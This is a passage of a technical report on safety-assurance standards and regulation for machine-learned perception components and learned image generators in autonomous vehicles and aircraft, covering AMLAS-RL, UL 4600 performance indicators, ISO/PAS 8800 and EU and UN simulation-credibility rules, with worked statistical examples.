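Borg and colleagues could in principle have trained their detector on photographs. But reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually needs a simulator, because it takes a huge number of attempts and real crashes do damage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts AMLAS into a version for reinforcement learning, called AMLAS-RL.

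They apply the four data requirements to the simulator instead of a fixed data set. Accuracy means the simulator reproduces real dynamics, so an action has the right effect. Completeness means it covers the operating environment, and relevance means its simulated sensor inputs match those of the deployed system. Balance concerns how training encourages the controller to explore and revisit situations. Plans for training, internal testing and independent verification replace the three data sets.

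Imrie and colleagues' example is a small wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It must succeed on at least 60% of missions, collide on no more than 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and collided 7.56% of the time. When the verification team started it close to the obstacle, its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose from about 16 steps to 23. They concluded that the vehicle did not meet its requirements in that situation and that the developers should return to stage 3.

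The example shows why it is useful to test difficult starting positions separately, but its statistics are too weak for a safety case. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is a little under 58%, so even the internal test did not establish a 60% success rate. The team also compared the average time in unsafe zones with a limit that applies to every mission.

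Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, and they leave evidence for the transfer to a physical robot for future work. AMLAS-RL therefore gives a team questions to answer about a simulator, but its example does not yet show how to answer them.

### Where a learned generator fits

AMLAS has no rules specifically for learned generators. In an example of test evidence in the 2021 guidance, a tool uses a GAN to create driving scenes that expose inconsistent behaviour. The evidence should list the scenes, the model's results and the correct labels, but the example includes no check that the scenes are realistic. The table below therefore applies AMLAS's general requirements to a generator such as the one for the runway.

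| Role of the generator | Place in AMLAS | Claim to add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training images | Stage 3, data requirements | Generated images improve the network's answers on real ones | Tests on real photographs of networks trained with and without them |
| Source of test images | Stages 3 and 5, verification data | The network errs on generated images as it does on real ones | Error rates on real and generated images of the same states |
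| Part of the environment description | Stage 1, context for the top claim | Known generator settings represent each permitted condition | Photographs from each condition, compared with images at those settings |
| Specification behind a proof | Stage 5, validity of the formal model | Every real image is close enough to a generated one for the same state | A coverage test on real photographs, and a proof with a matching margin |
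| Tool in integration testing | Stage 6, validity of the simulation | Simulated runs behave like real ones | Logged real runs, repeated in simulation from the same starting states |

Generated images need the least support when they are used for training, because later tests on real photographs can reveal any harm they do. When they are used for testing, there is no such later check. Suppose the runway network misjudges its position on 2% of generated wet-runway images but on 6% of real photographs taken in the same positions. The generated images might still improve training, but a failure rate measured on them would be a third of the true one.

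A generator can also make the verification data less independent of the development data. If engineers train it on the development photographs and then use it to make the verification images, a condition missing from the photographs is likely to be missing from the verification images too.

The argument can become circular if the environment description includes the generator. A team could define the ODD as every image the generator produces with latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. Coverage would then be perfect by definition, but a pilot looking at a wet runway could not tell whether the aircraft was inside the ODD. The description should start from conditions that people or instruments can observe, such as the height of the sun, and then state which settings represent them. The generator by Akinwande and colleagues makes this easier because its latent variables stand for recorded settings.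 But knowing which setting represents low sun does not prove that the images at that setting lie within the proof's distance *e* of every photograph taken in low sun.

Testing needs more than coverage, because impossible images and wrong frequencies can distort a failure rate. Integration testing also depends on the order of the images. Suppose the runway network places the aircraft 3 metres too far left in sunlight and 3 metres too far right in shade. On a real sunny day, the error persists and the controller settles 3 metres from the centreline. If the simulation draws new latent values every second, sun and shade alternate, the errors largely cancel and the aircraft stays near the centre. The simulated run would be wrong even though every frame could have a close match among real photographs. The proof avoids this problem because it allows the latent values to stay the same or change in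 any way.

In a white paper on synthetic data for defence, written with the company Faculty, Thales (2026) similarly warns that methods of assuring data for one purpose may not carry over to another. A team can still collect the real data for several roles at once. If it records whole runs, with the true position and steering command for every frame, it can use them to compare error rates, measure coverage and check simulated runs. Separate photographs would support only the first two.

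## UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and the monitoring of assumptions in service

AMLAS covers a single learned component, but a driverless vehicle also needs a safety case for the whole system, and that case has to remain true for years while roads, cameras and software change. Two documents deal with this wider task: UL 4600, an American standard for the safety case of a vehicle that operates without human supervision, and ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the AI inside road vehicles. Neither document's stated scope mentions learned image generators, so what follows about generators applies more general requirements to them.

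### What UL 4600 requires

The third and current edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), replaced editions from 2020 and 2022. It requires the developer to write a safety case consisting of claims, an argument and evidence. The safety case must cover everything that materially affects the vehicle's safety, including infrastructure and support services.

UL 4600 consists of numbered clauses, each followed by "prompt elements", topics that the developer must consider. Each prompt has a grade, from "mandatory" down to "recommended", with a separate grade for pitfalls (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain (ODD), but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. In one of UL's examples, the ODD excludes snow, but the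 safety case must still show that a vehicle caught in unexpected snow can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable.

Under UL 4600, an assessor examines the developer's safety case. The standard sets no pass mark for the vehicle and no acceptable level of risk, and it does not mandate any technology. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, describes the process in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021. The assessor must be independent but can work for the developer's own company, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to show the safety case to the public, and the assessment report states only how far the safety case conforms to the standard.

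### Applying UL 4600 to a generator

The scope of UL 4600 includes the effects of "potentially imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models". It also covers biased or inaccurate data, defects in engineering tools, tool qualification (showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its use) and changes in the environment over the vehicle's life. The developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite these factors. All of them apply to a learned generator, because it is a simulation model that engineers train on data and use as a tool.

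| Topic in UL 4600's scope | What the developer would have to show the assessor about a generator |
|---|---|
| Simulation models | Which claims depend on the generator, and its coverage of held-out real images at the distance *e* used in the proof |
| Data | Where and when the team took the photographs, on how many separate outings, and how it measured the true states |
| Tools | The versions of the generator and verification tool, and how the team would detect a fault in either |
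| Changes in the environment | Which changes, such as new road markings or a new camera, would make the coverage evidence out of date |
| Excluded conditions | How the vehicle recognises a condition that the generator does not cover, and what it does then |

The last row would be difficult for the original runway proof, because the proof's latent range does not correspond to any condition that a pilot or sensor could recognise. A developer therefore could not argue, as in UL's snow example, that the excluded cases are rare and that the vehicle stops when it encounters one.

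Confidentiality can also keep an authority from learning that a developer's main proof depends on an image generator. An authority that received only the assessment report could learn that the developer conforms to UL 4600, but it would have to ask for the safety case to learn about the generator.

### Can a weak argument conform?

These rules leave UL 4600 open to the criticism that a well-organised but weak argument can meet it. A developer might claim that its generator is adequate, cite a good FID score and link the two correctly in the diagram. An auditor checking for completeness and traceability could accept this, although nobody can tell from an FID score how many real images the generator misses. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

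The people behind the standard reply that it was never meant to replace engineering judgement. "We're trying to make sure you don't miss something that matters," Koopman says in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel that developed the standard, says in the same article that nobody can "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". He thinks it is meant to force developers to assemble a structured argument that honestly supports its main claim. Koopman also told Ansys, a simulation software company, that the standard asks developers to show measurably that they comply with their own safety case.

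Koopman has since proposed a stricter definition of a safety case. UL 4600 calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, while slides by Koopman (2024) call for a "compelling, comprehensible, and sound argument". In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A runway proof with an unsupported coverage premise could be part of a valid argument, but nobody would have shown that it was sound.

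The reply explains convincingly what the standard is for, but it relies heavily on the development team's assessment of its own work. For a generator, an assessor could reduce that reliance by keeping a set of real photographs that the developer has never seen and measuring coverage on them. UL 4600's other protection is to keep checking the claims once vehicles are in service.

### Safety performance indicators

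UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to monitor assumptions in service. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a 2021 post by Koopman and Aaron Kane, defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the safety case. A camera's rate of missed detections is not an SPI on its own, because nobody can tell from the rate whether the vehicle is safe enough.

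An SPI can require data from the whole fleet, unlike a monitor that stops a vehicle when something goes wrong. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident might be the allowed one, so the developer can detect a breach only by looking back over the fleet's data.

Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, which reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. One of its prompts also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) where evidence concerns aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce. A generator's coverage would fit that description, since a test team cannot recreate every kind of light and weather in which the camera will operate.

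### An indicator for coverage

UL 4600 was written mainly for road vehicles, but the same method works for the runway generator. Suppose a fleet of 20 driverless aircraft uses the runway network, and each aircraft makes five taxi runs a day. The safety case includes the claim that at most 0.1% of camera frames are uncovered.

On each run, the aircraft saves one frame, chosen at random, and records its true position and heading from an independent positioning system. The perception network's own estimate would not do, because it may be wrong. One frame per run is enough because frames from the same run are so alike. A program on the ground then searches for the closest generated image for each saved frame. The indicator is

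> uncovered share = number of saved frames further than *e* from every image generated for the same state ÷ number of saved frames.

The fleet saves 100 frames a day, so the team can evaluate the indicator in blocks of 3,000 frames, or 30 days. If the true uncovered share is exactly 0.1%, a block contains three uncovered frames on average, but chance alone will often produce four or five. The threshold therefore has to be higher than three. If the frames are independent and *m* is the average number of uncovered frames in a block, the probability of finding exactly *k* is approximately

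> *m*<sup>*k*</sup> exp(−*m*) / *k*!

With *m* = 3, the probability of eight or more uncovered frames in a block is 1.2%. Suppose the team declares a breach as soon as a block contains eight, or about 0.27% of a full block. The table shows how long the team would then take to notice different rates of uncovered frames.

| True uncovered share | Chance of a breach in one block | Average time to a breach |
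|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the claimed limit) | 1.2% | 7 years (a false alarm) |
| 0.2% | 26% | 16 weeks |
| 0.3% | 68% | 5 weeks |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 8 days |
| 10% | Almost 100% | Less than a day |

The indicator detects large changes quickly but can miss a doubling of the uncovered share for months. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. A fleet ten times as large would reach eight uncovered frames ten times as fast. Ratiu and colleagues note more generally that a claim can be false while its SPI still shows no violation.

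If uploading and reviewing the data adds two days, the team notices a rise to 1% after about ten days. At one steering decision a second and 40 seconds a run, the fleet makes 4,000 decisions a day, so about 400 decisions over those ten days would use uncovered frames. The network may handle all of them correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

In practice, uncovered frames tend to cluster. If the generator cannot reproduce snow and the whole fleet operates at one airport, the first eight runs on a snowy day are enough to cause a breach. Clustering also makes the false-alarm figure unreliable, because one unusual day can cause a breach. A good result in summer is not evidence of a good result in winter, so the team should report the share separately for each light and weather condition, with the number of days observed in each.

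### Faster warnings

The team can get an earlier warning by measuring the distance from each frame to the closest generated image for any state. This distance can't be larger than the distance to the closest image for the true state, so if it exceeds *e*, the frame is uncovered, provided the search has found the closest image. The check needs no record of the true state, so the team can run it on every frame. It would detect snow, but not a generator that swaps left and right. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes other warning signs that need no labels, such as a drop in the network's confidence in its answers or a shift in its internal features.

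The saved frames also support a second indicator, the number of covered frames on which the network gives an unacceptable answer. The team can keep counting these because it knows the true state for each saved frame. The threshold is zero, because a single such answer contradicts the certificate once the team has ruled out a labelling error.

### Responding to a breach

Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering speeds to restricting where the vehicles can operate or, in the extreme, grounding the fleet. For the runway generator, a sensible first step would be to stop relying on the certificate in the affected conditions. If the uncovered frames all show wet tarmac, the aircraft could taxi automatically only when the runway is dry. Engineers could then retrain the generator on the new frames, repeat the proof, and retest coverage on frames they did not use for retraining.

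UL 4600 requires developers to consider updating their SPIs whenever they assess the effects of a software update, and to link SPI data to the version of the component it came from. Each result for a generator should therefore identify the camera, the generator, the latent range and *e*. If the team measures distance in the perception network's features, the result should also identify that network.

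The monitoring can also fail, either because analysis takes too long or because the response does not work. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures. One detects losses that occur without any earlier breach of a lower-level SPI. If an aircraft left the runway because of a perception error while the coverage indicator was still below its threshold, the team would know that the indicator did not cover something important. Another detects new breaches that occur before the team has finished analysing the previous ones, which calls for immediate restrictions. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated these meta-SPIs in practice.

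### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk, so ISO/PAS 8800, like UL 4600, relies on an argument written for each project.

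ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific than UL 4600 about how to manage data. Each dataset has its own lifecycle, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the mandatory requirements for this lifecycle. The developer must look for shortcomings in the data, trace their causes, work out whether the shortcomings could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures.

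Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that developers use to derive requirements for a dataset, including completeness, representativeness and independence. A team violates independence if, for example, it splits consecutive frames of one video between the training and test sets. Ansys also mentions fidelity in its summary of the specification, and lists synthetic test cases among the suggested testing methods.

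In a worked example, Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same kind of stop-sign detector as in the AMLAS example. The team uses generative AI to add the missing rain, along with glare, and checks a random sample of the images for relevance and accuracy. If reviewers inspect 300 images and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the generated images have a fault they would recognise. But inspecting the images cannot reveal a kind of rain that the generator never produces, or show whether the detector makes the same errors in generated rain as in real rain.

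In the other example, Abbaspour and colleagues consider a network that mistakes shadows for obstacles. They suggest generating dangerous shadow scenes with a simulator or a generative world model, adding them to the test set and treating the results as objective evidence of safety in extreme conditions. The results are good evidence only to the extent that the generated shadows match real ones, and the example doesn't compare the two. In the same paper, they rate the simulator, CARLA, as only partly addressing representativeness.

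The example also shows that a precise requirement can be weak. Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, and define exactly when a dataset passes. A generator that labels its own images could quickly meet this requirement, however poor the images were. The team would need a separate requirement for how closely the images match real photographs.

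### The generator's place in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as image generators. The document also excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although developers can use it as a reference where no better guidance exists. A team could apply its general clause on confidence in the tools used for AI development to a generator. The document therefore sets more specific requirements for the images that a generator adds to a dataset than for the generator itself.

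When a proof covers everything a generator can draw, there may be no dataset of generated images to examine. Another requirement that Hawkins lists is more useful here. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the wider vehicle system. For a conditional certificate, this means reporting every permitted condition with no evidence of coverage. The vehicle team could then restrict the ODD or add another safeguard.

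ISO/PAS 8800 also includes an example safety argument. An August 2024 draft lists an "assurance claim point" for one of the example's assumptions, which marks it as needing its own supporting argument. A team could use an assurance claim point to attach coverage evidence to an assumption about the generator without turning the assumption into a goal.

### Recent use

Developers can combine these documents. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes using UL 4600 to structure claims and evidence. ISO 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, adds methods for design, verification and validation, along with risk criteria and monitoring after deployment. One annex of ISO 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a team following this approach would also have guidance on its data.

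Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks in the United States and Canada, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600, according to ULSE, the organisation that now maintains the standard. ULSE also describes a US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require a safety case for autonomous commercial trucks operating between states. The manufacturer would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving. This requirement would set the level of acceptable risk, which UL 4600 leaves open, but a developer using a generator would still have to work out how large an uncovered share that level allows.

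## Road-vehicle approval and the credibility of simulation

Under UL 4600, the assessor can work for the developer's company, but in Europe and many other places, a government authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulators have written detailed rules about the simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence, and an authority would most plausibly judge a generator under these rules. The rules cover simulation in general, and the discussion below applies them to learned generators.

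### How the European Union assesses a simulation toolchain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the approval rules for automated driving systems in vehicles that need no human driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or between two fixed hubs, as well as automated valet parking. One part deals with the credibility of the simulation toolchain, the models and software that produce virtual test results.

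The credibility assessment covers five properties. Capability is what the simulation can do and the risks that come with it. Accuracy is how well it reproduces the data it is meant to match. Correctness is the soundness of its data and algorithms, and usability concerns the training and experience its users need. Fitness for purpose is whether the simulation suits the driving system and its operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer may use the toolchain only within the limits that the assessment sets.

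A manufacturer that wants to use simulated runs to show, for example, that a driverless shuttle stops for pedestrians must store every version of the toolchain that produced results for the approval, and be able to trace each result to its version. It must document the data it used to validate the simulation and how it adjusted the simulation's parameters to fit real measurements. It must also state its modelling assumptions and justify the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results.

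The next step, verification, checks that the software correctly implements the intended models. The manufacturer looks for coding faults, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and searches the range of inputs for combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. A sensitivity analysis identifies the parameters that affect the results most.

Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as the rate at which the shuttle detects pedestrians or the moment it starts to brake, and sets how closely the two must agree. It then estimates the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, works out how that uncertainty affects the results, and adds safety margins to account for it.

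The Commission gives no formula for these margins, but a manufacturer could calculate one by comparing track tests with simulations. Suppose it runs 20 braking tests on a track and repeats each in simulation. On average, the real shuttle stops 0.2 metres closer to the pedestrian dummy than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the differences are normally distributed, the standard statistical factor for 20 tests is 2.396, so the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such differences are below 0.2 + 2.396 × 0.3, or about 0.92 metres. A simulated run should count as a pass only if the shuttle stops at least 0.92 metres further from the dummy than the required minimum. This margin is valid only for conditions like those of the 20 tests.

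The level of scrutiny depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. If a manufacturer relies on a proof that depends on a generator, that generator would be a clear candidate for a full assessment. A generator that only helped engineers choose track tests might need none.

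The authority reviews the manufacturer's documents, which together form a "simulation handbook", and may run physical tests of the complete toolchain. It may not override the manufacturer's judgement of its own staff's expertise. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has published technical guidance on the assessment. The United Nations includes similar principles in an annex to its Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible.

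### Where a certificate could fit in an EU approval

An EU approval cannot rest solely on simulation. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they are relevant to the ODD. These include a pedestrian target crossing the lane at 5 km/h, a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h, and at least five minutes of lane keeping. The tests take place under different environmental conditions but cannot cover every combination of light, weather and traffic. For conditions they leave out, the manufacturer must show the authority that the vehicle still drives safely.

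A conditional certificate could help with this demonstration. If the authority has watched the shuttle brake in dry weather and light rain, a proof over generated images could support the claim that the shuttle also brakes in heavier rain. The generator is a simulation model that the manufacturer uses for validation, even though the proof is not a simulated test run. On the most natural reading, the credibility rules therefore apply to the generator.

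The manufacturer can measure the generator's coverage of untested conditions only with real images from those conditions. Such images are easier to collect than test results, because a person can drive a vehicle with the same camera through heavy rain and record thousands of them without relying on the automated system. Images of a pedestrian a few metres ahead in that rain would still require a dummy and a closed road.

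### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two regulations for automated driving systems with harmonised technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for bringing such a regulation into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

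UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, recorded 12 votes for the global regulation and three abstentions. China, the European Union, Japan and the United States voted in favour. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty of the regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

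UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global regulation, requires each manufacturer to have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for keeping its vehicles safe during development and in service. It also requires a safety case showing that a particular driving system can safely perform the whole driving task. The manufacturer must combine virtual, track and road tests, then monitor its vehicles in service and report on them.

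*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance threshold. According to UNECE, Japan's representative similarly told the forum in March that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", which Consumer Reports (2026) considers insufficient without objective criteria for measuring whether a system meets it.

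#### Documenting the simulation

Just before the vote, the drafters added a paragraph on simulation. According to UNECE, it requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft also requires them to document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, so he has a commercial interest, but the duties he describes closely match the EU's.

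London also reports that the draft sets no minimum level of fidelity but requires the quality of a simulation to be proportionate to the risk. He thinks the drafters probably avoided an accuracy threshold because accuracy depends so much on how users configure a simulator. A manufacturer using a learned generator would therefore have to propose its own limit on the share of uncovered images and defend it to the authority.

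#### Two meanings of coverage

Regulation 185 requires evidence of "coverage", but the term has a different meaning there than it does for a generator. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how its tests reasonably cover the ODD and its boundaries, and state the method, measures and targets it used to judge this. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring this kind of coverage.

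A manufacturer could achieve complete scenario coverage with a generator that covers few real images. Suppose the ODD includes three levels of rain, four speeds and five positions for a pedestrian. The manufacturer could simulate all 60 combinations and report 100% coverage. If the generator draws every level of rain as light rain, 40 of the 60 results are for conditions that were never tested. The safety case therefore needs to report scenario coverage for the choice of tests and generator coverage for the images in them.

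#### Confirmatory testing

Assessors can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. In an explanation of the draft from April 2026, the European Commission expects any virtual confirmatory tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Another text, on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs, allows the assessor to ask for reasonable variations in the starting conditions, parameters or environment, as long as they are compatible with the toolchain's limits.

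Virtual confirmatory tests are good at exposing a manufacturer that has selected favourable scenarios, but they cannot reveal a faulty generator, because the assessor's variations would go through the same generator. A generator that draws wet tarmac too dark would do so in both the manufacturer's runs and the assessor's. To confirm that a generator is adequate, an assessor would need new photographs or physical tests.

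Whether anyone outside the company makes such a check will depend on the country. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the safety agency mainly investigates problems after deployment. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent evaluation, a safety case there could become a "self-attestation". This would be a particular problem for a generator, because an outsider cannot judge the generator's coverage from the finished vehicle.

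#### Guidance and planned amendments

A guidance document, still in draft, will explain the two regulations to manufacturers and authorities, including the rules on the credibility of simulation. UNECE says it creates no new obligations. The responsible working party sent a revised version to the forum for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027 (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

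The regulations will also change. The working group's new mandate, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with first drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a list of open issues on credibility and testing, and Japan proposed a review of systems in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. Japan's concerns, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, are limited visibility into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. The first and third apply equally to a generator that produces approval evidence. These amendments would be an obvious opportunity to add rules for learned simulation.

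### ISO/PAS 34506 and its three levels

Neither the EU nor the UN rules give a detailed procedure for judging a toolchain. *ISO/PAS 34506:2026*, a specification for qualifying virtual test environments, is meant to provide one. A Highways News article of 5 November 2026, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, describes it as the first internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulation is trustworthy. A manufacturer can use the specification to support its evidence under Regulation 185, but must still meet the regulation's requirements.

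The specification qualifies a simulation at three levels, which are its performance, how engineers developed it, and how testers use it. For a learned generator, the performance level would include coverage and state faithfulness on photographs kept out of training. The process level would include training data collection and version control. The level of use matters because even an excellent generator can produce worthless evidence if testers misuse it. For example, if engineers have measured its coverage only in daylight, testers have no basis for trusting the results of runs at dusk.

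Wayve, a British company that develops automated driving systems and its own learned world models, contributed to the specification. Its global policy lead, Daniel Quirke, welcomed the publication but told Highways News that he hoped it would "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". He did not name the methods, but his remark suggests that at least one contributor thinks the first edition does not fully cover newer kinds of simulation.

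### Requirements that carry over to a generator

Many of the EU requirements apply equally well to learned generators and conventional simulators. The table applies them to a generator that simulates the images from the shuttle's camera.

| EU requirement | What the manufacturer could provide for a generator |
|---|---|
| Define the scope and limits | A list of the conditions with measured coverage, and the latent range and distance *e* for each |
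| Store every version | The generator's weights and training data, with a version number on every result |
| Document the validation data | The date, place and weather of each outing, and the method of measuring the true state |
| Make random runs repeatable | The latent values for every frame, and the software and hardware that produced it |
| Describe the variance of random models | The share of runs whose outcome changes when only the latent values change |
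| Look for unrealistic behaviour | A search for states and latent values that produce impossible images or show the wrong state |
| Justify trust in outside suppliers | An account of the data from which a bought-in generator learned |

The variance requirement matters because a single simulation can easily miss a failure. Suppose the shuttle's network misses a pedestrian for 3% of the latent values in one scenario. A team that simulates the scenario once has a 97% chance of seeing a pass. If it repeats the scenario 100 times with a new latent value each time, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

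The last row could be the hardest to satisfy. A manufacturer might start from a large video generator that another company trained on undisclosed data. Even if the manufacturer documented its own photographs in full, it might still not know whether the generator's training data already included images of the same streets.

The EU rules also don't expressly require the manufacturer to keep its validation data separate from its calibration data, although it must document the validation data and the calibration procedure. This makes little difference for a physical simulator with a dozen adjustable parameters, which are too few to memorise thousands of images. A generator with millions of weights may memorise them, and its validation would then be as weak as the recall figure for the runway generator. An authority can address this by asking for results on photographs that were not used to train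 or calibrate the generator.

### Requirements that assume a physical model

Three other parts of a credibility assessment work well for a simulator built from physical laws but poorly for a learned generator.

#### Tracing an error to its cause

London divides rFpro's validation work into the environment (including weather and light), the scene (including objects and their materials) and the sensor (the simulated camera). If the simulated images are too bright, engineers can check the sun, the reflectance of the road and the camera's exposure one by one. A conditional GAN has no separate part for any of these, so engineers who notice that its images are too bright can usually only add data or change the training and see whether the images improve.

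Some verification steps are therefore easy to complete but uninformative. Rounding errors in a generator are tiny compared with the errors that come from training, and there is no exact solution to compare its images with. A manufacturer could document the numerical errors perfectly and learn nothing about whether the generated rain resembles real rain. Similarly, sensitivity analysis might show that the third latent variable affects braking most, but nobody can measure that variable on a road. The generator by Akinwande and colleagues avoids part of this problem because its settings are recorded.

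#### Behaviour between tested conditions

The European Commission wants the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A physical model gives some reason to expect this. In a common model of fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the fog's density. If tests at a few densities confirm the formula, it can also be used for the densities between them. A learned generator could match thin and thick fog but produce something quite different from real fog at a density in between.

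A manufacturer can limit this risk if it knows how quickly results can change. Let *c* be a condition, such as the height of the sun, and *c*<sub>0</sub> the nearest condition with real test data. For each condition, compare the distance at which the network first detects a pedestrian in real images with the same distance in generated ones. If these distances change by at most *L*<sub>real</sub> and *L*<sub>gen</sub> per unit of *c*, then

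> gap at *c* ≤ gap at *c*<sub>0</sub> + (*L*<sub>real</sub> + *L*<sub>gen</sub>) × |*c* − *c*<sub>0</sub>|.

Suppose the two detection distances differ by 1 metre when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, and each can change by at most 0.5 metres per degree. At 25 degrees, they could differ by as much as 1 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 5 = 6 metres. If the manufacturer instead collects data at every second degree and never finds a gap above 1 metre, the gap can be at most 2 metres anywhere in the range, because every sun height is within one degree of a tested one.

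Verification tools could in principle calculate *L*<sub>gen</sub>, because the generator and the perception network are both known. The manufacturer has to justify *L*<sub>real</sub> from physics or measurements, which may be impossible in some conditions. For example, a low sun coming out from behind a building can suddenly dazzle a camera, and then no reasonable limit applies.

#### Validating the parts separately

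With a conventional simulator, engineers can validate the models of the environment, the camera and the vehicle before they test everything together. The EU rules require validation of one or more of the individual models, larger subsystems or the complete system. A learned generator's lack of separate parts therefore doesn't disqualify it, but the manufacturer loses two benefits.

The first benefit is protection against errors that cancel out. Suppose a generator draws rain too heavily, which makes pedestrians harder to detect, but also draws pedestrians with too much contrast, which makes them easier to detect. The current perception network detects 96% of pedestrians in both generated and real images, so the complete system passes validation. Engineers then retrain the network to handle rain better. The excess rain no longer matters much, but the excess contrast still helps, so the detection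 rate rises to 99% in generated images and only 97% in real ones. Separate checks of the rain and the pedestrians could have revealed both errors at the start. A coverage test that uses pixel distance also gives some protection, because it compares the images without using the network.

The other benefit is that engineers can replace one part at a time. If the shuttle gets a new camera, the team with a conventional simulator can update the camera model, validate it, and check that it works with the rest of the simulator. The team with a learned generator may have to collect new photographs, retrain the generator, and measure its coverage again in every permitted condition.

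### Uncertainty that remains after approval

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainties about automated vehicles. Inspectors cannot fully examine how such a vehicle will behave on real roads, so Regulation 2022/1426 restricts it to an operational design domain (ODD), requires tests of its overall behaviour in selected scenarios instead of its components' mechanisms, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

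The regulation relies heavily on in-service reports. A manufacturer must notify authorities without delay of collisions that cause injuries or serious damage. It has one month to report certain other events, such as operation outside the ODD. Each year, it must also show that the system's performance is consistent with the assessment made before sale.

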